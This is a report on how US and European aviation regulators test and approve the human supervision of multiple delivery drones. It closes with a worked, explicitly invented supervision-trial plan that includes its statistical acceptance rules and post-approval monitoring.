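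The best arrangement is probably a safety case that includes a test under the authority's control. The company would make the case for which hazards matter and what success rate it needs. The authority would then choose the supervisors from the duty roster and the events from a large, unpublished collection. For example, inspectors visiting a control centre in a British pilot could give 20 remote assistants three recorded scenes each. If nobody made a mistake, and the correlation between one person's answers was 0.1, the 60 answers would count as about 50 independent ones and would rule out error rates above about 6%. The company would still have to explain in its safety case why 6% is low enough, perhaps by showing that its vehicles reject most wrong answers. After a major change to the software or displays, the inspectors could return with new scenes.

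## How aviation authorities approve drones on flight-test evidence

Aviation authorities have set tougher tests than road authorities, but almost all of those tests concern the aircraft. To certify a delivery drone in the United States, a company may have to fly it for many hours without a serious failure, with one pilot supervising as many drones at once as the company wants approval for. The test does not require anyone to count the hazards that the pilot misses.

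### The durability and reliability test

The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) set out this test for Amazon's MK27-2, a drone about two metres wide that weighed up to 89 pounds. Amazon proposed to fly it at up to 60 knots and no higher than 400 feet, over people and beyond visual line of sight, with one pilot for up to 20 drones. Amazon has since moved to a newer model, but the criteria remain a good guide to the method.

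The company was applying for a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design. An airliner manufacturer gets one partly by analysing how each system could fail and how likely each failure is. The FAA judged that analysis inappropriate for a smaller, simpler aircraft and chose instead to rely on test flights of the whole drone, an approach it calls durability and reliability testing.

The drone must complete the test without any failure that leads to a loss of control, a departure from its permitted area, an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area, or a "loss of flight", which means that it cannot finish its trip as planned. For example, a drone that lands by parachute in someone's garden has failed the test.

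Several rules make the test hard to rig. Once a drone has begun testing, the company must report every flight it makes, so it cannot leave out the bad ones. The flights must cover the distances, weights, temperatures, winds and routes that the company wants approved, including the worst combinations of them. The control station and other supporting equipment must meet the minimum specification without exceeding it, which prevents a company from passing with an excellent radio link and then using a poor one in service.

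The criteria set no fixed number of flight hours. The FAA agrees on a method with each company based on where the drone will fly, and expects fewer hours for rural farm work than for city deliveries. If the agreed total were 3,000 hours, completing them without a failure would rule out failure rates above about one per 1,000 flight hours.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked that a company not automatically have to restart its flight hours after one failure if it could find the cause and prove that it had fixed it. The FAA replied that it wanted a successful run of flight hours and did not intend to require analysis. When another commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA answered that none would be. This policy guards against companies explaining away every crash, but it may also discourage improvements. EASA said that requiring so many flight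 hours would limit later changes to the drone. The FAA said it was still developing procedures for such changes.

A second group of tests covers what the FAA calls probable failures. The company must show what happens when the propulsion, data link, satellite navigation, control station or a flight control with no backup fails. Each test takes place at the most critical point of the flight, while the pilot supervises the largest number of drones. The drone passes if it stays under control and inside its area. When the data link fails, it must immediately circle, land or carry out another planned action without waiting for the pilot.

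### How little the test measures the pilot

The staged failures resemble the injected events of a supervision trial, and the FAA deserves credit for requiring them at the highest ratio. But the criteria judge the result by what happens to the drone:

| Event during testing | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The drone makes an emergency landing outside the recovery area | Fails |
| In a staged link failure, the pilot notices nothing and the drone returns home by itself | Passes |
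| In a staged motor failure, the pilot responds two minutes late but the drone stays under control and in its area | Passes |
| The pilot overlooks an aeroplane that passes 100 metres away | None |

A very reliable drone could therefore pass even if its pilot contributes nothing. That may be acceptable for hazards the drone handles alone, but passing would not show that the pilot can handle the hazards the safety case leaves to them.

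The test also contains less supervision than its flight hours suggest. If the company flew all 3,000 hours with 20 drones per pilot, its pilots would be on duty for only 150 hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts. If a drone needed a person once every 500 flight hours, the pilots would face six such occasions. Succeeding in all six would rule out only failure rates above 39%.

Under the FAA's criteria, tests "must not require exceptional piloting skill or alertness". The FAA said it wanted companies to pass with average pilots who hold ordinary pilot certificates, not with experts who have thousands of hours. This is a sensible safeguard against companies using their best pilots, but the criteria include no measure of alertness. Pilots who know that one crash could ruin months of flying are likely to watch more closely than they would on a routine flight. Droneport Texas, one of the commenters,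 objected that nobody had defined average skill for remote pilots, who take no practical exam.

The FAA originally planned to cover the control station as part of the design. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA, the main US airline pilots' union), Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and two individuals asked for more, including rules on alerts, handing control from one pilot to another, and designs that reduce the harm from long periods with little to do. The FAA instead restricted the type certificate to the aircraft. It still checks that the control station gives the pilot the necessary information, and it can make the station's minimum specification a condition of the certificate. But it left the assessment of the whole system and its operation, including the questions about boredom and handovers, to a later operational approval.

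The pilot must be able to change a drone's route or end its flight safely. Honeywell, an aerospace manufacturer, asked the FAA to accept an automatic system that could do this instead. The FAA refused because the pilot is directly responsible for the flight. The company therefore has to prove that the pilot's command works, which is much easier than proving that the pilot will give it in time.

This matters most for collisions. ALPA wanted every drone to have equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft. The FAA left the equipment optional because companies can reduce the risk in other ways, such as restricting where they fly and having the pilot reroute the drone. A company that relies on the pilot needs to show that the drone will turn on command, but not how many approaching aeroplanes the pilot notices while supervising 19 other drones.

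### The dispute over 20 drones per pilot

ALPA and four individuals questioned whether one pilot could safely supervise 20 drones. ALPA wanted the FAA to commission more studies before it wrote any criteria. The Small UAV Coalition asked for criteria that would allow more than 20.

The FAA replied that its tests would resolve the question for this drone. The company had to fly at its highest ratio of drones to pilots and demonstrate probable failures at that ratio. It would fail if the ratio caused a loss of control or containment. These tests would detect a ratio so high that drones crash or stray during them, but they would not necessarily show that a pilot who can handle one problem cannot handle two at once.

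ALPA's second objection concerned that case. The union argued that a 20:1 ratio is safe only if the chance of several drones needing the pilot at once is "extremely remote", and doubted this was feasible because of interference with satellite navigation and unexpected gusts. In FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, an extremely remote failure is one that nobody expects in the life of a single aeroplane, though it may happen a few times across all aeroplanes of the type. The FAA quoted this definition, then said it would base the minimum reliability on Amazon's proposed operation. It did not accept the union's standard or give another figure.

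Ordinary overlaps between requests for help would easily fail the union's standard. Suppose each drone needs a minute of help once every 100 flight hours, independently of the others. A pilot supervising 20 drones would get a second request while handling the first about once every 1,600 hours, or once in 200 shifts. A company with ten such pilots on duty around the clock would see this about once a week.

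But most of these overlaps would be harmless if the second drone could safely wait. If only one request in 100 is too urgent to wait, an urgent request would arrive while the pilot was busy about once every 160,000 hours. ALPA's standard is therefore too strict for drones that can usually wait safely for the pilot. It would make more sense to apply it to simultaneous problems that the pilot has to solve immediately.

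The union's argument is much stronger for shared causes such as interference or a gust front. The criteria require a test of satellite navigation failure at the highest ratio, but do not specify whether one drone or all of them must lose the signal. Cutting the signal to all 20 at once would directly address the union's objection, and a company could run most of this test safely with simulated drones on the pilot's normal screens.

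### Approval by waiver and exemption

A company with a type-certified drone still needs permission to run a delivery service. In the United States, that has usually meant a waiver or exemption from rules written for other kinds of flying. The FAA's rules for small drones, known as Part 107, cover aircraft under 55 pounds. They require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, and do not let a pilot fly more than one at a time. The FAA can waive these limits if an applicant shows that the flights would be safe under the terms of the waiver. Heavier drones such as the MK27-2 fall outside Part 107, and a cargo delivery company also needs an air carrier certificate. According to a timeline published by the FAA (2026), seven drone operators have such certificates.

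Waivers for flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) are much more common. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, counted more than 657 active waivers in mid-2025.

The FAA has approved 20 drones per pilot for the delivery company Matternet, and several drones per pilot for the drone maker Skydio. Little of the evidence behind these approvals is public, so outsiders cannot tell how many pilots took part in any trial, which hazards they faced or how many they missed. Without these details, another company cannot treat Matternet's ratio as evidence for its own, since its drones may need help more often or its pilots may have to talk to staff on the ground at every site. The Asylon flight tests supported only six drones per operator, but they are more useful to other companies because the published report included the late responses.

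Individual approvals let the FAA fit the conditions to one site and one kind of flight, and start with a low ratio and raise it as evidence accumulates. But applicants may struggle to find out what evidence would be enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FAA look for ways to explain more clearly how applicants can meet its requirements and how it reviews their requests, and the FAA agreed. GAO also recommended a complete strategy for bringing drones into the airspace, but that recommendation was still open when GAO checked in March 2026.

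A clearer process would especially help trials of supervision. A company planning a trial of 20 supervisors needs to know beforehand whether the FAA will want 50 staged conflicts or 500, and whether simulated drones count. Otherwise it may spend money on extra flight hours, which are easy to collect but provide little evidence about the supervisors.

### The proposed Part 108 rule

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule that would replace most of these individual approvals. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. According to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the FAA missed that deadline, and the rule was still under federal review on 8 December. Ryan had reported a few days earlier that the White House office that examines new regulations had been reviewing it since 10 July. The details below could therefore still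 change.

Under the proposal, a company would need either a permit or a certificate. The FAA describes permits, which could cover package delivery, as a quick route for lower-risk work with limits on fleet size, weight and scope. Certificates would be for higher-risk flights. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, explains that certificate holders would need validation testing, FAA-accepted training and a safety management system. A small delivery company with a permit could therefore start work with less outside scrutiny of its supervisors than a large one with a certificate. That is reasonable if a small fleet puts few people at risk, but a company with only 20 drones could still have one person supervise all of them.

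The aircraft would no longer need a type certificate like the one Amazon sought. Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* describes a system of "airworthiness acceptance" based on industry standards. Manufacturers would test their drones against those standards and work out the operating limits themselves.

A standards body could improve how supervision is tested by writing a test that specifies the number of supervisors, the staged hazards and the pass mark. The FAA could then accept it as a means of compliance (a test or analysis that an authority accepts as proof that a requirement is met). RTCA's standard for detect-and-avoid equipment is a precedent, since its response times came from trials with pilots. The risk is that the industry would be writing the test it has to pass. A standard that covers motors, batteries and radio links in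 detail but requires only "adequate" supervision would not close the present gap.

An operations supervisor and flight coordinators would replace the remote pilot. The supervisor's duties would include making sure staff are adequately trained, according to the trade publication Autonomy Global (2025). Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation rather than fly the drones directly, according to a later article by DLA Piper. Industry groups and many operators objected that this would effectively rule out manual control.

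High-level commands make a supervisor's job easier to test. If the only choices are to hold, return or land, reviewers can decide in advance which is correct for each hazard, and the supervisor spends little time working out how to carry out the command. The operators' objection is strongest when the automation itself is at fault. For example, a command to return home doesn't help if the drone's position estimate is wrong. A trial under Part 108 should include cases where the drone accepts a command and then does something else, to test whether the coordinator notices and has another way to stop it.

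DroneUp, a drone delivery company, "unequivocally opposes" replacing the remote pilot with a flight coordinator who needs no pilot certificate. It wants training modelled on the rules for specialists who staff air ambulance helicopter control centres. A pilot certificate is one of the few checks on the supervisor that the company does not control, although it would not prove that someone can supervise 20 drones, because no pilot examination tests that. Without it, a trial of the company's own staff becomes more important. Durability test results would also be harder to carry over, because the MK27-2 criteria were based on pilots with ordinary certificates.

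The uncertainty about evidence could remain under the proposed rule because the FAA would still judge supervision ratios case by case. The rule would also set duty and rest limits, according to a guide by the training company Pilot Institute. These limits should reduce fatigue, but they do not show how well a coordinator performs in the last hours allowed.

The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight, and industry associations asked for a simplified path that recognises the safety records of companies that already have waivers. Such a record is good evidence that a company's drones are reliable on the routes it has flown. It should count for much less when the company wants each person to supervise more drones, because a company that has flown safely for two years with three drones per person has no record with 15.

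### Who gives way

Part 108 would also change what the supervisor has to watch for. In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones. Ryan's list of exceptions includes aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, aircraft in busy controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas. Daleo reports that ALPA and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association fear the proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on these provisions.

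A head-on encounter illustrates the pilots' concern. A light aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and an MK27-2 at its maximum cruising speed would approach each other at about 81 metres per second. According to figures in the FAA's collision-avoidance guidance, the aeroplane's pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see the drone and get out of the way, so the pilot has to spot it about a kilometre away. At that distance the drone looks about a fifth as wide as the full moon. A flight coordinator whose display relies on electronic broadcasts would not see the aeroplane if it wasn't broadcasting its position.

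A company running a trial could leave aircraft that don't broadcast their position out of its staged hazards, on the grounds that they are supposed to give way. This would raise its coordinators' scores without reducing the collision risk. A company that does this should at least estimate how many such aircraft fly near its routes and state that its success rate excludes them.

GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) criticises the FAA's planning for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, which could help them avoid collisions but isn't possible with existing technology. The proposed rule would require drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, but the FAA had not identified further steps towards two-way communication. GAO recommended that it develop and carry out such steps, including deciding who is responsible for them.

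Two-way communication could help a supervisor considerably. For example, an aeroplane's pilot might announce a turn away from the drone, so the supervisor would not need to make the drone descend. But two-way communication could also add messages to read and answer, and communication was among the heaviest demands in the trials with several aircraft. A company that installed such a system would need to test its supervisors again.

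### The BEYOND programme

The FAA also collects operating experience through BEYOND, a programme in which state, local and tribal governments work with companies on drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA announced a second phase on 27 August 2026 with up to eight new participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 To Expand Drone Integration* (2026). Quinn (2026), in *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*, reported that this would double the number of participants.

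More participants will help only if their data are reliable. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* describes seven recommendations that the Transportation Department's Inspector General had made about the programme's goals and data. One was to set up a process for validating the data, to improve accuracy and reduce manual work. The FAA accepted all seven and planned to carry them out by 31 May 2026, about three months before it announced the new phase.

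Together, BEYOND's participants could estimate how often a drone needs a person, which single companies struggle to do. Suppose 16 participants each fly 5,000 hours a year, and a conflict that the automation does not resolve occurs once every 2,500 hours. One participant would record about two such conflicts a year, too few to estimate their frequency with any useful precision. All 16 would record about 32, enough to estimate it to within roughly 35%. They would all have to define a conflict the same way and search their recordings for conflicts that supervisors missed. If they counted only the conflicts that supervisors reported, less attentive supervisors would make drones appear to need a person less often.

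### What Europe's SORA asks of the crew

European authorities start by assessing the operation. When EASA asked how the MK27-2 test fitted with SORA, its risk assessment method, the FAA declined to compare them because SORA leads to an operational approval, not a type certificate. This makes SORA more relevant to supervision, because the approval covers the crew, procedures and equipment.

An applicant first describes the flights. The risk to people on the ground depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below, and the risk in the air depends on how likely the drone is to meet crewed aircraft. These two risks determine which of six levels the operation falls into. The level determines how strictly the applicant must meet a list of safety objectives, several of which concern the crew. Crew members must be trained, fit for duty and able to coordinate, and someone must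 have evaluated whether the controls and displays suit the work.

Riskier operations require stronger proof. At the lowest standard, an applicant can usually declare that it meets an objective. At the middle standard, it needs supporting evidence, such as tests, simulations or operating experience, and at the highest, an independent body has to check. For controls and displays, an engineering analysis may be enough at the lowest standard, a demonstration or simulation at the middle one, and a demonstration or simulation with an outside witness at the highest. SORA therefore examines the supervisor's tools more directly than the American durability test does. But the method does not prescribe a number of supervisors or staged events, so an applicant could meet even the highest standard without showing that supervisors catch any particular percentage of hazards in time.

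SORA's requirements for avoiding other aircraft are more precise, and are the closest either system comes to setting a target for the supervisor. SORA sets no requirement where the air risk is lowest. In the next three classes, the risk ratio must be no higher than 0.66, 0.33 and 0.1 respectively, which means the operation must prevent about a third, two thirds and nine tenths of the collisions that would otherwise happen. These figures cover the detection equipment, the people and the drone's manoeuvre together.

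In the class with the 0.66 limit, where plans need to detect only about half of nearby aircraft, the drone must carry out a command within five seconds and be able to descend to a safe height in less than a minute. For the human decision, the applicant only has to write down how it will detect traffic and when it will act. The next class also requires an assessment of whether the tools let the remote pilot decide within five seconds of seeing the traffic indication. Five seconds is plausible if the pilot always responds by descending, as Asylon's operators did. It looks optimistic if the pilot has to choose a direction, since the FAA allows nine seconds to recognise a collision course and choose a turn.

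A company can still derive a testable claim from these requirements. To prevent 34% of collisions while detecting only half of the aircraft, the crew and drone must successfully avoid 68% of those they detect. Eight independent staged conflicts without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. At this level, however, SORA accepts the company's declaration, so the company does not have to stage these conflicts.

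## Adapting road and aircraft trials to drones: a worked plan

A drone company can borrow much of its supervision trial from tests of drivers and airline crews, especially the methods for measuring people. It will need mostly different ways to keep the trial safe, because those used in the earlier tests rely on a person in the vehicle or on a vehicle that can stop and wait.

| Method | Does it carry over? | What a drone trial does |
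|---|---|---|
| Surprise hazard with no alert (test tracks) | Yes | Uses a virtual aeroplane instead of a soft obstacle |
| Same people try every arrangement (remote-driving experiment) | Yes | Each supervisor works at both ratios |
| Workload comparison with a proven arrangement (airliner crews) | Yes | Compares the new ratio with the one already in service |
| One pilot suddenly incapacitated (airliner crews) | With changes | A colleague takes over several drones at once |
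| Safety driver takes the wheel | No | A hidden backstop takes over through a second control link |
| Vehicle stops at the roadside | No | The drone stays in a contained area and lands automatically |
| Vehicle waits for an answer | Only while the battery lasts | Every request has a deadline |
| Vehicles get into trouble one at a time | No | The team also stages failures that affect every drone |

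The incapacitation test is harder with several drones. In one of the trials at Asylon, the security-drone company, an operator left the desk without warning. According to Ljungren, the second person in the control centre needed about 30 seconds to understand the situation and contact the safety pilots. That is longer than the 18-second limit for avoiding an aeroplane in the earlier example.

### Replacing the brakes and the roadside

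A safety driver can brake without a radio signal, but a drone's backstop needs a data link that does not fail along with the supervisor's. Asylon gave its operators a tablet that used the mobile network, so they could still command the drones if the control centre lost its internet connection. When the team staged an internet failure during a security incident, though, the second person could not rejoin the crew's shared voice call. The two could still talk because they were sitting a few feet apart, but people in different buildings could not have. A trial team should cut each link separately, then cut the power to the control centre, which may disable both links.

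A car is usually out of danger once it stops at the roadside, but a drone has to stay inside an area where it can do little harm until it lands. Ljungren sizes the buffer between flying areas from the drone's speed and the longest time it could take to deal with a loss of control. Crewed aviation traditionally allows one second to recognise a problem in cruising flight and three to respond. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres in those four seconds, but 360 metres if its supervisor takes 18 seconds. The company should therefore size the buffer using the slow responses from its own trial, or have the drone enforce the boundary itself.

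The automatic landing needs its own tests. Asylon's drones were designed to land if satellite navigation failed, using air pressure to estimate their height. They had to descend fast enough to avoid an aeroplane, then slow down near the ground to limit injuries.

These tests are much cheaper than the equivalent for an airliner, because nobody is on board and a bad landing on empty ground damages only the drone. If six drones each land once every ten minutes, the team can complete 59 landings in under two hours and 299 in just over eight. If no landing fails, those totals would support success rates of 95% and 99%, respectively. The team should spread the landings over different days and wind conditions.

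The main disadvantage of testing with drones is that a single problem can affect many drones or supervisors at once. Weather is the most common hazard for delivery drones over Dallas, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review profile of a supervisor at the delivery company FlyTrex. The supervisor recalled bringing a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. A gust front could force every drone in the area to return. Delivery companies in Dallas also share their drones' positions through a common network, so a fault there could affect several companies' supervisors.

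### The claim

An imaginary delivery company has 60 supervisors, each of whom watches up to three drones. It wants to raise the limit to six so that it needs fewer supervisors at a time. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a package-delivery permit could cover 100 drones under the proposed Part 108 rule. Supervising all of them at once would take 34 people at three drones each, but only 17 at six.

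Six drones per supervisor is not unusual. According to FAA (2024), the FlyTrex supervisor watches up to ten at busy times, and Wing proposed up to 20 per pilot for its 15-pound Hummingbird. These figures do not show that this company's supervisors can manage six. Commercial UAV News reports that a NASA-sponsored working group on the subject has moved away from looking only at the number of drones per supervisor. Research presented at the group's 2025 meeting identified communication, rather than the number of drones, as the main influence on workload. The company's trial therefore has to record calls and messages, and the supervisors must handle them as they would in service.

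The company writes its claim as a comparison: "At any hour of an eight-hour shift, supervisors of six drones miss at most three percentage points more hazards than supervisors of three drones." A supervisor misses a hazard if they give no suitable command before the deadline.

The three-point margin comes from the hazard analysis, which allows supervisors to miss up to 10% of these hazards. The company expects them to miss about 2% with three drones, so the margin would permit about 5% with six. The gap between 5% and 10% leaves some allowance for real hazards being rarer and harder to spot than staged ones. The margin is still generous, because it would let misses more than double.

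### The events

Each supervisor faces 12 staged hazards at each ratio. The company has worked out the deadlines from its own time budgets.

| Hazard | Suitable action | Deadline | Events per person at each ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crewed aircraft appears on a collision course, with no alert | Order the drone to descend | 18 seconds | 4 |
| The same, while the supervisor is launching or helping another drone | Order the drone to descend | 18 seconds | 2 |
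| A drone accepts a command but does something else | Stop it through the second link | 30 seconds | 2 |
| Wind rises above the limit just after a take-off | Stop launches and recall the drone | 60 seconds | 2 |
| Someone walks under a drone that is lowering a parcel | Stop the delivery | 10 seconds | 1 |
| Satellite navigation fails across the area | Order every drone to land | 60 seconds | 1 |

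Half of the events are aircraft conflicts because the hazard analysis relies most on the supervisor for those. Some occur during launches because an operator at Asylon, while launching six drones in sequence, seemed absorbed in the checklists and did not appear to check the drones already flying.

The team also stages 24 harmless encounters per person at each ratio, such as an aeroplane that will pass at a safe distance, to count needless interventions.

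### The stages

The company first draws up a timeline of the supervisor's tasks to check on paper that supervising six drones is feasible. Ljungren recommends that at least five representative operators then complete every test case in the simulator, including shared failures and a sudden handover to a colleague, before at least two of them fly real drones. The flights cannot begin until the simulator trials have confirmed the timeline, the workload ratings are acceptable, and the team has found the cause of any potentially hazardous result.

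Five people are enough to discover that a display is confusing, but too few to measure a miss rate. If five supervisors each handled 12 events without a miss, that would rule out only miss rates above about 10%, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person. The company therefore uses five supervisors in the simulator to find faults, and keeps them out of the live trial because they have seen the scripts.

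At a closed site, the team flies six real drones over empty ground. It cuts the links, tests the automatic landing and checks that the backstop can take over when a supervisor deliberately does nothing. The FAA criteria for Amazon's MK27-2 include another useful test. A company that wants to transfer a drone between control stations has to demonstrate that only one station can control it at a time. Without that limit, a supervisor and a backstop could send the drone opposite commands.

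For the live stage, the company draws 24 supervisors at random from the duty roster. They have all supervised three drones at a time for months, so each first spends two weeks supervising six, with no staged events. Without that practice, mistakes caused by unfamiliarity could look like the effect of a heavier workload. Half then start the trial with three drones and half with six.

The 12 events at each ratio then occur at random times over six eight-hour shifts, one every four hours on average. Supervisors get a 15-minute break every two hours, which Ljungren suggests as a minimum based on guidance for air traffic controllers. In total, the 24 supervisors work 288 shifts with staged events.

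When someone supervises six drones, two colleagues from the existing service can each watch three of them from another room and take over if necessary. Those colleagues would be on duty anyway, so the main extra cost is the 288 shifts. The authority still has to agree beforehand who is responsible for each flight.

The trial can stage most aircraft conflicts just by adding a virtual aeroplane to the map. To stage a navigation failure or a drone that doesn't follow commands, the console switches to simulated copies of the drones in the same positions, while the backstops look after the real ones. The supervisor sees no change except the fault.

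### The acceptance rules

Before the trial, the company files five rules with the authority. Six drones must pass all of them:

- **Comparison:** the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase in misses is below three percentage points.
- **Minimum performance:** the upper bound on the miss rate with six drones is below 10%.
- **Needless interventions:** the upper bound with six drones is below 10% of harmless encounters.
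- **Individuals:** nobody misses four or more of the 12 events with six drones.
- **Shared failure:** after a navigation failure, every drone reaches a clear landing place even if the supervisor does nothing.

A good group should rarely fail the rule about individuals by chance. If everyone had a true miss rate of 4%, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one of the 24 missed four or more.

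Supervisors also fill in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each shift, and the team logs their calls, waiting requests and response times. These measures can help explain a result but cannot change it.

### An invented result

Suppose the trial produced the following invented data:

| Hazard | Events at each ratio | Misses with three drones | Misses with six drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, no alert | 96 | 3 | 3 |
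| Aircraft, supervisor busy with another drone | 48 | 1 | 4 |
| Drone does not follow a command | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| Wind above the limit | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| Person under a delivery | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Satellite navigation failure | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **288** | **6 (2.1%)** | **11 (3.8%)** |

The share of hazards that supervisors missed was 1.7 percentage points higher with six drones, but the difference is not statistically significant. After allowing for clustering, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time if the two ratios were equally safe.

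That does not show that they are equally safe, so the comparison rule uses the upper bound instead. The ordinary standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.0208 × 0.9792 + 0.0382 × 0.9618) / 288] = 0.0141, or 1.41 percentage points

With 12 events per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1. The standard error grows by the square root of that:

upper bound = 1.7 + 1.645 × √2.1 × 1.41 = 5.1 percentage points

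The data are therefore compatible with a loss of about five points, which exceeds the three-point margin, so the authority does not approve six drones.

This calculation is cautious because it treats the data as unpaired, although the same people worked at both ratios. But a less cautious method would not support the claim either. If all the events were independent, the bound would be 4.1 points. If the differences between supervisors were the same at both ratios and cancelled out completely, it would still be about 3.9.

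The results with six drones meet the other four rules. The upper bound on the miss rate is just under 8%. Supervisors intervened needlessly in 15 of 576 harmless encounters, which puts the upper bound on that rate below 6%. The worst-performing supervisor missed three events. Supervisors missed two navigation failures, and in both the simulated drones landed safely by themselves.

It matters that supervisors did slightly better with three drones than with six, though the company could reasonably object that six met its hazard analysis's limit of 10% of hazards missed. It matters mainly because staged hazards came every four hours, while real ones may be months apart. The true miss rates are therefore probably higher at both ratios, which affects the comparison between them less than it affects the result against the 10% limit. The company also agreed to both rules, and an authority that dropped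 whichever rule a company failed would approve far too many bad regimes.

### What to test next

Repeating the same trial on a larger scale would be a poor choice. If six drones really add 1.7 points, the company would need about 4,700 events at each ratio for an 80% chance of passing. At 12 events per person, that would take nearly 390 supervisors.

It would be better to reduce the misses. All five extra misses came when the supervisor was busy with another drone or when every drone had the same problem. This pattern may be a coincidence, because with six kinds of hazard, one or two are likely to stand out by chance. But it fits what happened at Asylon, where the slowest response to traffic came during a third simultaneous alert.

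One possible remedy is to hand a drone with a problem to a colleague, as an Asylon operator did. The delivery company could add one such colleague for every four supervisors. Five people would then oversee 24 drones, or 4.8 each, which is still more than three.

The next trial should also use a better analysis. With six misses at three drones, the company could have passed the comparison only with six or fewer misses at six drones. Even if the true miss rate was 2% at both ratios, the trial had only about a 55% chance of passing. Comparing each supervisor's two results would raise that chance to about 85% with the same 24 supervisors and 12 events, provided that differences between people largely cancel out. The company has to choose this method before the new trial and include the failed trial in its report.

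Alternatively, the company could test four drones. If misses rise steadily with the number of drones, going from three to four would add about 0.6 points. The company would need about 440 events at each ratio for an 80% chance of passing, or 19 for each of its 24 supervisors, again if the pairing works well. It should not approve four just by interpolating between the results for three and six, because a fourth drone might, for example, require a second screen and cause most of the increase by itself.

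Approving six drones only for the hours or routes where nobody missed anything would be unsafe, because with only 11 misses, many parts of the trial will have a perfect record by luck. A quiet route is a reasonable place to try six drones next, but it needs its own trial.

### The decision document

The authority should limit the service to the conditions of the trial. The FAA takes a similar approach to the aircraft itself. For the MK27-2, limits found in testing go into the flight manual, and the company must test night flying to get approval for it. Asylon's flight tests were all in daylight, although the project considered its requirements suitable for night flights too. They may be suitable for the drones, but the tests provide no direct evidence about operators at night.

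For the imaginary company, the document might read:

| Condition in the trial | Limit on the service |
|---|---|
| Three drones met the required miss rate; six failed the comparison | Three drones per supervisor; six only in a new trial with backstops |
| Eight-hour shifts with a break every two hours | No longer shifts and no fewer breaks |
| Events from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. | No flights outside those hours |
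| Up to eight requests for help per supervisor in an hour | No new launches while requests exceed that rate |
| Up to four crewed aircraft an hour near each route | Flights on the route pause when traffic is heavier |
| Both control links working | No take-off with only one |
| One version of the software, displays and procedures | No change without the checks described in the approval |

The approval for three drones stands, now with better evidence, because the trial's upper bound on the miss rate with three drones is about 5%. The document should give that figure and the number of supervisors and events it is based on.

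The company should not set an operating limit at a condition just because that condition occurred once. If the wind exceeded 10 metres per second during only three staged events, and the supervisors handled all three, that would rule out only miss rates above 63%. The wind limit should stay at 10 metres per second until the company has more evidence.

### Monitoring after approval

Ljungren recommends annual proficiency checks based on the hardest test cases, and a programme to monitor whether safety measures are working. The checks can show that supervisors still know what to do. But supervisors know when a check is coming, so the company also needs unannounced events during ordinary work.

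The company could stage 24 tests a month, each for a randomly chosen supervisor, with a colleague ready to take over. If four or more of the 72 tests in a quarter end in a miss, the company tells the authority and looks for the cause. With a true miss rate of 2%, this would happen in about 6% of quarters, or once every four or five years. If the miss rate had risen to 10%, the company would have about a 94% chance of seeing four or more misses in a single quarter.

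These events are also much rarer than those in the trial, with each supervisor facing one only every two or three months. If supervisors miss a larger share of them and nothing else has changed, the frequent events in the trial probably kept people unusually alert. The authority should then rely on the newer figure, even if that means reducing the number of drones.

The company should also keep logging how often real hazards occur, including those nobody noticed when they happened, and how often two drones need help at the same time.

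### Changes that require a new test

An approval applies to the method of supervision that the company tested. UPS's drone delivery company encountered this limit when it asked for changes to an exemption covering flights in several states, supervised from one remote centre. Its pilots would rely either on observers watching the sky or on a display fed by ground-based surveillance. The FAA asked for more information about the company's risk assessment and test results, according to an agency letter. Replacing observers with a display changes how a supervisor notices an aeroplane, even if the drones stay the same.

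The amount of new testing should depend on how much the change could affect the supervisor:

| Change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| More drones per supervisor, longer shifts or fewer colleagues on duty | Runs a full trial |
| Drones take on new tasks or hand more decisions to people | Updates the hazard analysis, then runs a full trial of the affected hazards |
| New display, alert setting or command | Runs a 72-event check |
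| New area, with traffic and requests within the tested limits | Runs a 72-event check using local hazards |
| New area, with traffic or requests above those limits | Runs a full trial |
| Four or more misses in a quarter | Finds and fixes the cause, then runs a 72-event check |
| New part that does not affect flight behaviour, alerts or displays | Explains in writing why supervision is unaffected |

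In the 72-event check, 24 supervisors face three events each, and four or more misses in total lead to a full trial. The check can catch a large rise in the miss rate but would probably not catch a small one. If the rate rose from 2% to 4%, the check would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

Alert settings belong on the list because an over-sensitive setting contributed to the Asylon operator's late response. Changes in automation matter more. Ljungren says any change in the level of automation requires a new hazard assessment and human factors analysis. That includes upgrades, since better automation can make supervisors less attentive.

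Small updates can add up, just as small increases in the ratio can. The authority should therefore compare each updated version with the one used in the last full trial, and set a date by which the company must run another full trial.
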